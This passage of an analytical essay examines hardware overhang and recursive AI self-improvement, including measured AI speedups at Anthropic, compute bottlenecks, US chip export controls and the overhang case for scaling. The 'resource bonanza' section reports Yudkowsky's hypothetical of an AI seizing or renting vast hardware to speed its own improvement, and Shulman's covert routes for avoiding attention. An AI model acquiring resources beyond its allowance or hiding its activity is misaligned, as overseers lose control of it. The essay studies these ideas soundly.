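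To double its knowledge, a project has to do as much research as it has done so far, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is below 1, the workforce less than doubles in that time, and the next doubling takes longer. If r is 1, the workforce doubles too, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the workforce more than doubles, so each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

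Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers.

| r | First doubling of knowledge | Second doubling | The same doublings with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 10 months, then 14 months |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 8 months each |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 6 months, then 3 months |

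At r = 2, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, which add up to 10 years. Knowledge cannot become infinite, so the formula must fail before then, for example because software reaches the best possible efficiency. But nearly all the improvement would come at the very end.

With ten times the hardware, the project reaches any given level of knowledge in a tenth of the time, because h and t appear in the solution only as a product. At r = 2, knowledge becomes infinite after one year instead of ten. At r = 0.5, the percentage growth rate still falls over time, but the project's knowledge approaches 100 times what it would have been on the same date with the original hardware.

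Shulman wrote that steady doubling requires e to be a very specific function of s, and that "we will need a different function for each possible value of h". The first claim is right, since only r = 1 gives steady doubling on fixed hardware. The second holds only if he meant doubling at one particular speed, because with e = a × s, knowledge doubles steadily for any h, and more hardware only shortens the doubling time. To keep the doubling time at 6.9 years with ten times the hardware, a would have to be a tenth as large.

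He also wrote that ten times more hardware than steady doubling requires would cause an immediate explosion. In his equation, h multiplies the whole right-hand side, so for any function e, extra hardware speeds up the same course of events but can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

A very large amount of hardware could still produce something that looks like an explosion. Shulman thought that a government might give the project much of the country's server capacity, and that a staff of thousands could become the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of brilliant scientists. Going from 1,000 emulated researchers to 10 million multiplies h by 10,000. Even at r = 0.5, the project's knowledge would then grow about 250,000-fold in the first year, and its efficiency about 500-fold.

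This result assumes that 10 million researchers achieve as much in one hour as 1,000 researchers do in 10,000 hours. Sandberg's 2010 doubts about rare insights that must come in sequence apply fully here. If research can't be split into that many parallel parts, most of the 10 million will be waiting for someone else's result.

### The resource bonanza

In December 2008, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that takes over or rents 10,000 times as much hardware, an instance of what he called a "resource bonanza". He was more cautious than Shulman about the benefit. In Shulman's equation, that much extra hardware would cut the time needed for fifty years of planned improvements to less than two days, whereas Yudkowsky allowed that it might take five years. If 10,000 times the hardware makes research only ten times faster, the project with r = 0.5 raises its efficiency 1.5-fold in the first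 year instead of 500-fold.

Yudkowsky compared a large gain in hardware to adding uranium to a pile until a dying reaction begins to grow. Shulman's equation has no such threshold, so a single gain in hardware would not have this effect, but hardware that keeps growing with knowledge could. If hardware h rises in proportion to s^q, where s is knowledge, the growth of knowledge depends on s^(r+q), and the explosion begins when r + q exceeds 1. A project with r = 0.7 would slow down on fixed chips, but with q = 0.4 it would accelerate.

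Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might find a service with practically unlimited demand and rent huge amounts of computing power, using half of it to pay the bills. Shulman proposed similar routes for a company that wanted to avoid attention. Its fast emulations could write music, games and books to sell online without disclosing who made them, or the company could secretly negotiate with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their servers.

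Hanson objected that being rich doesn't make a firm better at finding ways to get richer. A project could spend its profits on research, but so could anyone else with money. Yudkowsky answered that the project gets its emulated researchers "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson replied that using an emulation costs the project the income it could have earned by renting it out, and that if buying from oneself were such an advantage, firms would combine into large cooperatives. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman accepted this only where lenders can rely on contracts and governments leave the technology in private hands.

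AI companies have since followed something like the renting route, but with people making the decisions. They sell access to their models and use the income, along with investors' money, to get more chips for research and customers. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill grew about ninetyfold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, but that took about three years, and managers negotiated the contracts. No AI is known to have seized or rented chips on that scale to speed up its own improvement.

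Miller's point about borrowing has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest labs are planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits, but Anthropic's case suggests money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Yudkowsky and Shulman were right, though, that a developer can have an advantage in using its own AI. As Mowshowitz notes, companies have internal models that are better than anything they sell, so competitors cannot rent the same AI researchers.

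Unlike a sudden seizure of idle computers, buying compute is also limited by chip production. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their compute faster than the world's total has grown, which they can do by taking a larger share of it. If they come to hold most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make more.

### AI's measured effect on AI research

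The evidence from early 2025 gave little support to the idea of AI speeding up its own development. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers working on their own open-source projects took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. They believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The result applies only to early-2025 tools and one kind of work, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

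A year later, Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. The median respondent to a March 2026 survey estimated a fourfold increase in their output. Taken literally, that could mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such a large effect was very unlikely. Anthropic said in April that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

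Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this might mean for their research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest standard formula gives:

researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the earlier level

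The estimate changes little if code and other work are moderately easier or harder to substitute for each other. Differences in the code itself matter more. AI might use nearly twice as many lines for the same function, which would lower the estimate to about twofold. Researchers may also be producing programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, and noted that some colleagues at METR disagreed.

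Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under twofold, though the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

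In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

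Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from METR's November assessment, the most thorough so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

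Other reasonable ways for METR to analyse the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The copies were therefore speeding up a human research team, whereas in Shulman's scenario they would largely replace it.

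Doubling overall progress could require much more than doubling research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that capabilities come from both larger training runs and better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra arrives at about ten times as much, after allowing for uncertainty about the threefold figure and for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

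Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, close to Cotra's figure of 10. The 2025 trial and the many assumptions in Cotra's calculation make this agreement less reassuring. Kwa, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, estimated that a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' output would double the pace of research and development. Much of the gap between 3.5 and 10 arises because Cotra asks how fast methods must improve to make up for training compute that has not accelerated.

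Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu did not quantify the effect. Both could be right if the effect grew quickly in the autumn, or if AI's help only kept progress on its earlier trend.

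Even people who follow the subject closely had expected less from AI in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Whether experiments use up the chips

Shulman's equation includes only the hardware needed to run the AI researchers. They would also need hardware to train models, because they can't find out whether their ideas work by thinking alone. If experiments and similar work already take up most of a lab's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a million extra researchers might have to wait for compute.

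How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour L and experiment compute C are equally important at the start, a common formula for the speed of research is:

speed = [½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows the result when labour grows and compute for experiments stays fixed. The last column combines this formula with Shulman's equation and gives the value of r above which software improvement would still explode.

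| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | r needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | No value is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | Above 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | Above 1 |

With σ = 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double the pace. With σ = 2, the need for experiments slows progress at first, but labour eventually replaces experiments and Shulman's original condition applies again.

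Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They fitted this kind of formula in two ways to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The simpler version indicated that compute and labour are substitutes (σ above 1), so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. The second version, which allowed for the growing size of leading models and the resulting increase in the compute needed for each full-scale experiment, indicated that compute and labour are complements (σ below 1), in which case the explosion would stall.

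The choice between the two depends on whether researchers need experiments at the largest scale. If small experiments predict the results of large ones, a fixed stock of chips can support a growing number of useful tests as software improves. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale weakens this argument, because a researcher limited to small runs might never notice such an improvement. But better researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop bad ones sooner and waste fewer runs on faulty code. People have learned to do all of these things to some extent, but nobody knows how much better an AI could do them.

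The value of r is no better known. If the efficiency of AI software tripled each year while the total stock of research doubled, r would be about 1.6. But compute for experiments also grew and accounts for part of the gain, so the true value would be lower. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. r could therefore be above or below the threshold.

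*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence about Anthropic's prospects, but it doesn't settle the dispute about existing chips, because Anthropic keeps adding new ones. Readers also can't check METR's finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

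Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the extra chips explain much of what METR measured. He starts from Greenblatt's formula:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute for research^0.45

If AI makes researchers three times as productive, a sensible lab will also want three times as much compute to test their ideas. If the lab gets it, progress becomes three times as fast, compared with 1.8 times as fast from the extra labour alone. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by labour's share attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI.

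METR's finding about training compute does not rebut this argument, because a lab can give more chips to experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. Tadepalli's calculation is weaker if the extra chips are hard to get. A lab has to buy them or take them from customers and training, and if their cost rises steeply, it will fall short of the threefold increase in the example. METR might also reasonably credit AI with experiments that nobody would have run without it. However, an overhang claim is about what AI researchers would do with the chips already there, and compute that a lab has to add cannot be evidence of that.

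Kwa's figures show how much the added compute can contribute. He estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year even without help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be about five times as fast. AI's help and the extra chips would each account for a two- to threefold speedup.

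### What would count as an explosion

An explosion in Shulman's sense has two observable features that distinguish it from merely fast progress: AI does most of the research, and progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of chips is fixed or grows no faster than before.

A capability index rises by roughly the same amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, so a straight line on it already represents exponential growth in effective compute. If better tools made every researcher twice as fast and nothing else changed, the line would become steeper once and then stay straight, as it would after a single increase in h at r = 1. In an explosion, the line would keep getting steeper.

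The index has accelerated before without AI doing the research, by about 90 percent in April 2024 according to Epoch AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic is similar, so it could in principle represent another one-off gain. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect METR time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point anyway, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks could probably do so over several months.

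No explosion had appeared by December 2026. AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which is the first step in Shulman's argument. Evidence from early 2025 gave little reason to expect this so soon. But people still did essential parts of the work, the number of chips was growing rapidly, and the data cover only about a year of faster progress. Nobody has given capable AI researchers a fixed stock of chips and watched what happened, so Shulman's prediction about existing hardware remains untested.

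Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If she is right, the evidence should soon be much clearer. Anthropic's pace rose about 18 months after the general acceleration of April 2024. If such increases are coming closer together, another near-doubling should begin before April 2027. The 18-month interval is only a rough guide, because the two estimates use different indexes and groups of models.

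## Proposals to slow chip progress, and what export controls showed

If surplus hardware would make a breakthrough in AI more dangerous, one remedy is to slow chip progress so that the surplus stays small. Three writers considered this between 2010 and 2014, but none recommended it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions were imposed for military and economic reasons, but their results are the best available evidence of how scarce hardware affects AI research.

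### What each writer expected slower chips to do

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg worried that a late, sharp breakthrough would catch society unprepared and give developers strong reasons to neglect safety. As insurance, he suggested limits on arms races and "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law", which would leave less spare hardware when the breakthrough came. He doubted anyone would do it, because most groups would not expect the breakthrough and would have little reason to pay for protection year after year. One alternative was to fund brain scanning and neuroscience so brain emulation might arrive while hardware was still scarce.

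In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), Gwern assumed that emulating a brain takes enormous computing power, while an AI designed from scratch might need far less if someone found efficient algorithms. Slower chip progress would therefore make emulation less likely to come first, which matters to people who think emulations would be dangerous. Gwern declined to argue that slowing chips was worth the lost economic growth, and asked only whether governments could do so. Anthony Berglas had earlier proposed a ban on making faster computers, but later decided that such a ban could not work.

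Bostrom weighed the effects of faster hardware in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, summarised in a reading group's guide, *Superintelligence 27*. Faster hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built. It would also increase the overhang and so speed up an intelligence explosion. Bostrom saw one advantage in this, which was that a single group would be more likely to end up in control and avoid a contest between several. The disadvantages were that people would have less time to respond, it would be harder to limit the hardware an AI could reach, and small, careless projects would have a better chance.

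He concluded that faster hardware is probably undesirable for humanity's long-run future. People alive now might still prefer speed, because advanced technology could save their lives. But he thought that nobody had much influence over the pace of hardware progress, and that efforts to reduce the danger should focus elsewhere.

### A few factories

Gwern argues that governments could slow chip progress because so few factories make chips. Twenty companies could produce chips at the older 130-nanometre standard, but only five could at 22 or 20 nanometres. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. Nobody could hide a competitive factory, because it is too large and uses too much power and water. In December 2010, a 0.07-second voltage drop at one Toshiba plant cut the world's flash memory production for the quarter by 7.5 percent.

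The industry has since become more concentrated. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make the most advanced processors in large numbers, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Gwern was right that a few governments could control this industry if they agreed.

Gwern also used hard drives to show how long a disruption can last. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit the centre of a region that made a quarter of the world's drives. Prices per gigabyte had been halving every year. If research had continued during the repairs, prices might have fallen faster afterwards to catch up with the old trend. Gwern instead forecast that they would resume halving from their higher level. That implied 79 gigabytes per dollar by August 2014, but the actual figure was 33.

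This is evidence against automatic catch-up growth, but the floods were not the only cause. Mergers had left three manufacturers, which weakened competition, and customers were moving from desktop computers to tablets.

### Better chips or bigger budgets

Chip progress slowed without any government arranging it. Computing power per dollar has recently grown by a factor of 1.3 a year, and at that rate it takes almost nine years to grow tenfold. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates implied 3.7 to 6.4 years. These figures cover different kinds of computers, so the comparison is rough. Training compute nevertheless grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. The table divides that growth between spending and computation per dollar, using the average yearly rate for each.

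| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Factor over 62 months |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 2.4 | 92 |
| More computation per dollar | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Remainder | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Total | 4.2 | about 1,600 |

The rest probably comes mostly from less precise arithmetic and from circuits designed for neural networks, which the 1.3 figure does not fully capture. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 61 percent of the growth. Processors got much faster but also more expensive. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 does about eight times as much neural-network arithmetic per second as its V100 of 2017, at roughly three times the price.

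If computation per dollar had stopped improving in 2020 and companies had kept their actual budgets, the largest training run of July 2025 would have been about a quarter of its actual size, or roughly a year behind. If the remainder had disappeared as well, the delay would have been two years. Companies might also have raised or cut their budgets.

So slowing Moore's law would have delayed large training runs only modestly, because most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. A limit on how many chips a developer can buy would restrict that spending directly. Slowing Moore's law would also have delayed AI itself, not just brain emulation. Gwern had hoped that AI would come from efficient algorithms, but the language models that arrived first needed some of the largest computers in the world.

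### The export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues export controls that limit both the quality and the number of chips that Chinese companies can buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an overall tightening since October 2022, with some reversals, aimed at the computing power that Chinese companies need for frontier AI.

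| Date | Change | Result for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that combine high speed with fast connections to other chips | No A100 or H100; NVIDIA sells the A800 and H800, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Limits based on processing power alone, whatever the connections | No A800 or H800; NVIDIA designs the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's speed |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese AI chips become harder to make |
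| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stop |
| Summer 2025 | The United States agrees to license the H20 again | Beijing discourages purchases |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, a better version of the H100 | Many approvals, few deliveries |
| November 2026 | Licence required for data centres that serve Chinese companies from abroad | NVIDIA has also stopped shipping the H200 |

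The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader and would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

### DeepSeek's two thousand chips

DeepSeek-V3 became the best-known example of what a Chinese lab could do under these rules. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 processors in just under two months. The training used 2.8 million processor-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour.

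DeepSeek's technical report says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of running the model for users. Buying the processors at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. In 2024, OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research and development compute budget on final training runs. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, the compute behind V3 would have cost about $56 million. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 processors of the H100's generation.

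DeepSeek was months behind the leaders in capability despite being years behind in training compute. Its V3 model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, which is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 and about a third more than Google used for PaLM, published 32 months before V3. On Epoch AI's index, V3 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only six months older.

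### Whether scarcity produced the efficiency

Some of DeepSeek's engineering was clearly a response to the controls. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but its connections to neighbouring chips are less than half as fast. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and scheduled work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. A company with H100s would have had less reason to do this. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

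Other savings would have appealed to any developer. Google's Switch Transformer had already used only a small part of its parameters for each token in 2021, and V3's 8-bit arithmetic speeds up unrestricted chips too. American companies were also making their models cheaper, and OpenAI released GPT-4o mini five months before V3.

The overall gain was also not obviously faster than the trend. V3 used about 6.4 times less compute than GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. Over 21 months, the older estimate of a threefold yearly improvement in methods implies 6.8 times less compute for the same capability, and the newer sixfold estimate implies 23 times less. V3 scores about 7 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, so its gain at equal capability must have been larger than 6.4 times, but it could easily lie between 6.8 and 23. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly where the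 existing trend in costs would have put it. He runs a competitor and supports the controls, but these figures are consistent with his view.

Scarcity therefore changed what some engineers worked on. It is much less clear that scarcity made Chinese labs improve their methods faster than American ones. DeepSeek-V3 is also poor evidence about a strict limit on chips, because it was trained on H800s, which NVIDIA could legally sell to China for the first year of the controls.

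### Months behind

According to Epoch AI, every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been 4 to 14 months behind, with an average of seven. For 2026, Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The open models have been four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, but the comparison includes other countries' models and leaves out closed Chinese ones, so the lower average doesn't establish that China has narrowed its gap.

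The two figures for 2026 also seem to disagree. Epoch AI finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The figures may differ because of how people measure the gap, a problem scaling01 discusses in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models at intervals, so a follower rarely matches a leader's score exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader releases a model scoring 150 in January and one scoring 160 in July, and a follower reaches 156 in October. The follower is three months behind the July model, which it hasn't quite matched, and nine months behind the January model, which it has passed. A straight line between the leader's two scores gives a gap of about five and a half months. scaling01 prefers to compare fitted lines, which depend less on when models happen to be released.

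Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap had "effectively closed". DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent (Business Today, 2026). The previous edition of the AI Index took such scores from Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. If the 2026 edition did the same, a 2.7 percent lead on a rating of about 1,500 is 40 points, and users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small difference in what people notice in a conversation, but it is weak evidence about hard problems that only the leading model can solve.

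The gap did not keep widening on any of these measures after the controls began, but the measures cannot show how large the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese developers might have caught up, or they might still have trailed by the same few months because American companies spent more.

### The partial reopening

If scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient with their hardware, they should progress unusually fast once they get more good chips. The reopening of exports in 2025 and 2026 might have tested this, but very few chips arrived.

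Donald Trump said in 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips, according to congressional records (EconoTimes 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

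By then the main obstacle was China's own government, which wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology and withheld permission for large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by early November, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong. On 17 November NVIDIA said that it had stopped shipping the chip to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts licensed sales in the previous quarter at $2.4 billion. That would be $4,000 for each chip in the reported stockpile, far below the market price, so either NVIDIA booked most sales of the stockpiled chips in other periods or places, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believed.

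The chips in Hong Kong are a literal hardware overhang, since the hardware exists and only permission is missing. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second. Suppose a training run gets 40 percent of that speed for 100 days.

| H200 processors | Training compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | About Llama 3.1, ten times DeepSeek-V3 |
| 60,000, a tenth of the stockpile | 2.1 × 10^26 | About half of Grok 3 |
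| 600,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | About twice GPT-6 Astra |

If Beijing released the whole stockpile and ten companies shared it equally, each could train a model with about half the compute xAI had used by February 2025. With newer methods, such a model could be very good, but the chips alone would not put any one of the companies ahead of the American frontier. Pooling all the chips could put one ahead, if a data centre were ready to hold them.

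The 10,000 chips that some companies did receive could support a training run ten times the size of V3's. But they arrived between August and early November, and a 100-day run followed by further training and tests would produce a model no earlier than early 2027. Catch-up growth therefore can't be judged from the lack of a jump by December 2026, or from any narrowing of the gap earlier that year, before the chips were delivered.

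### Ways around the controls

The controls also restricted China's supply less than the rules suggest. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and Chinese internet companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of A800s before the rules were tightened in 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought another 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Gwern was probably right that nobody could run a secret chip factory, but export controls have to track finished chips, which are small enough to carry in a suitcase.

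Prices suggest the workarounds did not end the shortage. AsiaOne reported that by late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker graphics card that the rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

Companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to import. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres abroad. It gives no technical evidence, and "every" may be too strong, but renting was common enough for the US government to act. BIS (2026) says its November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries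 to get around the controls.

Morrison Foerster explains that the new rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s, little more than a third of the number of chips in the cluster that trained V3. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. If governments enforce the rule, Chinese developers will face a much more severe shortage than any so far.

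Stockpiles, smuggling and renting make the controls look less effective than a real shortage would be. Two other confounders complicate inferences about software from the Chinese results. DeepSeek started from published research, including the transformer and much of the later work on training it. Chinese labs may also have trained on the outputs of American models, which gives a smaller developer some of the benefit of a larger one's compute. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek has said that V3's training data came from ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

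These shortcuts work only if someone else is ahead. In the worldwide slowdown that Sandberg and Gwern had in mind, no country would have a better-equipped rival whose methods and models it could copy. Chinese labs stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute, but AI could have progressed much more slowly if every lab had been short of chips.

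## The claim that a pause stores up a jump and early scaling prevents one

Sandberg suggested slowing chip progress so that less hardware would be sitting unused when a breakthrough came. The opposite approach is to use hardware as soon as it exists. On this argument, a halt in training ends in a burst of catch-up growth, which gives society no time to adjust to the levels of ability in between. If developers always train the largest models they can, new abilities arrive in smaller steps. An AI company can therefore present its own rapid growth as a safety measure.

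### From a remark in 2020 to a company's strategy

An early version of the claim dates from July 2020, two months after GPT-3. In the LessWrong post "Developmental Stages of GPTs", the user orthonormal remarked in passing that scaling "at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang", but didn't estimate by how much. Andy Jones opened his own post that month by quoting the remark, and answered that an overhang might already exist. Both could be right, since training GPT-3 used a little of the spare capacity, and richer companies could see from the result how much was left.

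OpenAI's well-known version of the argument, published in February 2023, restates an older idea. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition to AGI (AI systems generally smarter than humans) is better than a sudden one. He added that many at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly "due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff here means the period in which the first AGI leads to much more powerful successors.

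Readers disagreed about what this meant. One objected that companies could still expand their training runs enormously, so an AGI built soon would arrive with plenty of unused compute available. That reader was right about the room for growth, as training compute has risen nearly fiftyfold since GPT-4. Another thought Altman meant that after a ten-year delay, an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

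One of these readers also pointed out that the phrase "short timelines" doesn't distinguish between two ways AGI could arrive after ten years. Researchers could keep training models throughout, using new chips along the way. Or they could stop for ten years and then build AGI almost at once with the accumulated chips, which would produce a jump that continuous training would avoid.

OpenAI's later conduct fits the argument poorly. Altman had argued that AGI is safer while compute is scarce, but in February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production. The plan for up to $500 billion of data centres followed a year later. Chips that a company uses at once do not lie idle, but more factories still make compute less scarce. Critics suspected that Altman had used the overhang argument to justify what he wanted to do anyway.

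### The pause that did not happen

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading labs did not agree to a joint pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, whose largest version used more than twice GPT-4's compute. The overhang forecast was about what would happen after a pause, and no pause took place, so steady progress since 2023 is no evidence of what a pause would have done.

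Even full compliance with a six-month pause would have been a weak test of the claim. Training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year since GPT-3, so it doubles roughly every six months. An increase of that size is hard to distinguish from the usual difference between successive models.

In 2026 the companies themselves took up the idea of slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a caution flag, although there was no formal agreement to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that several heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown by September.

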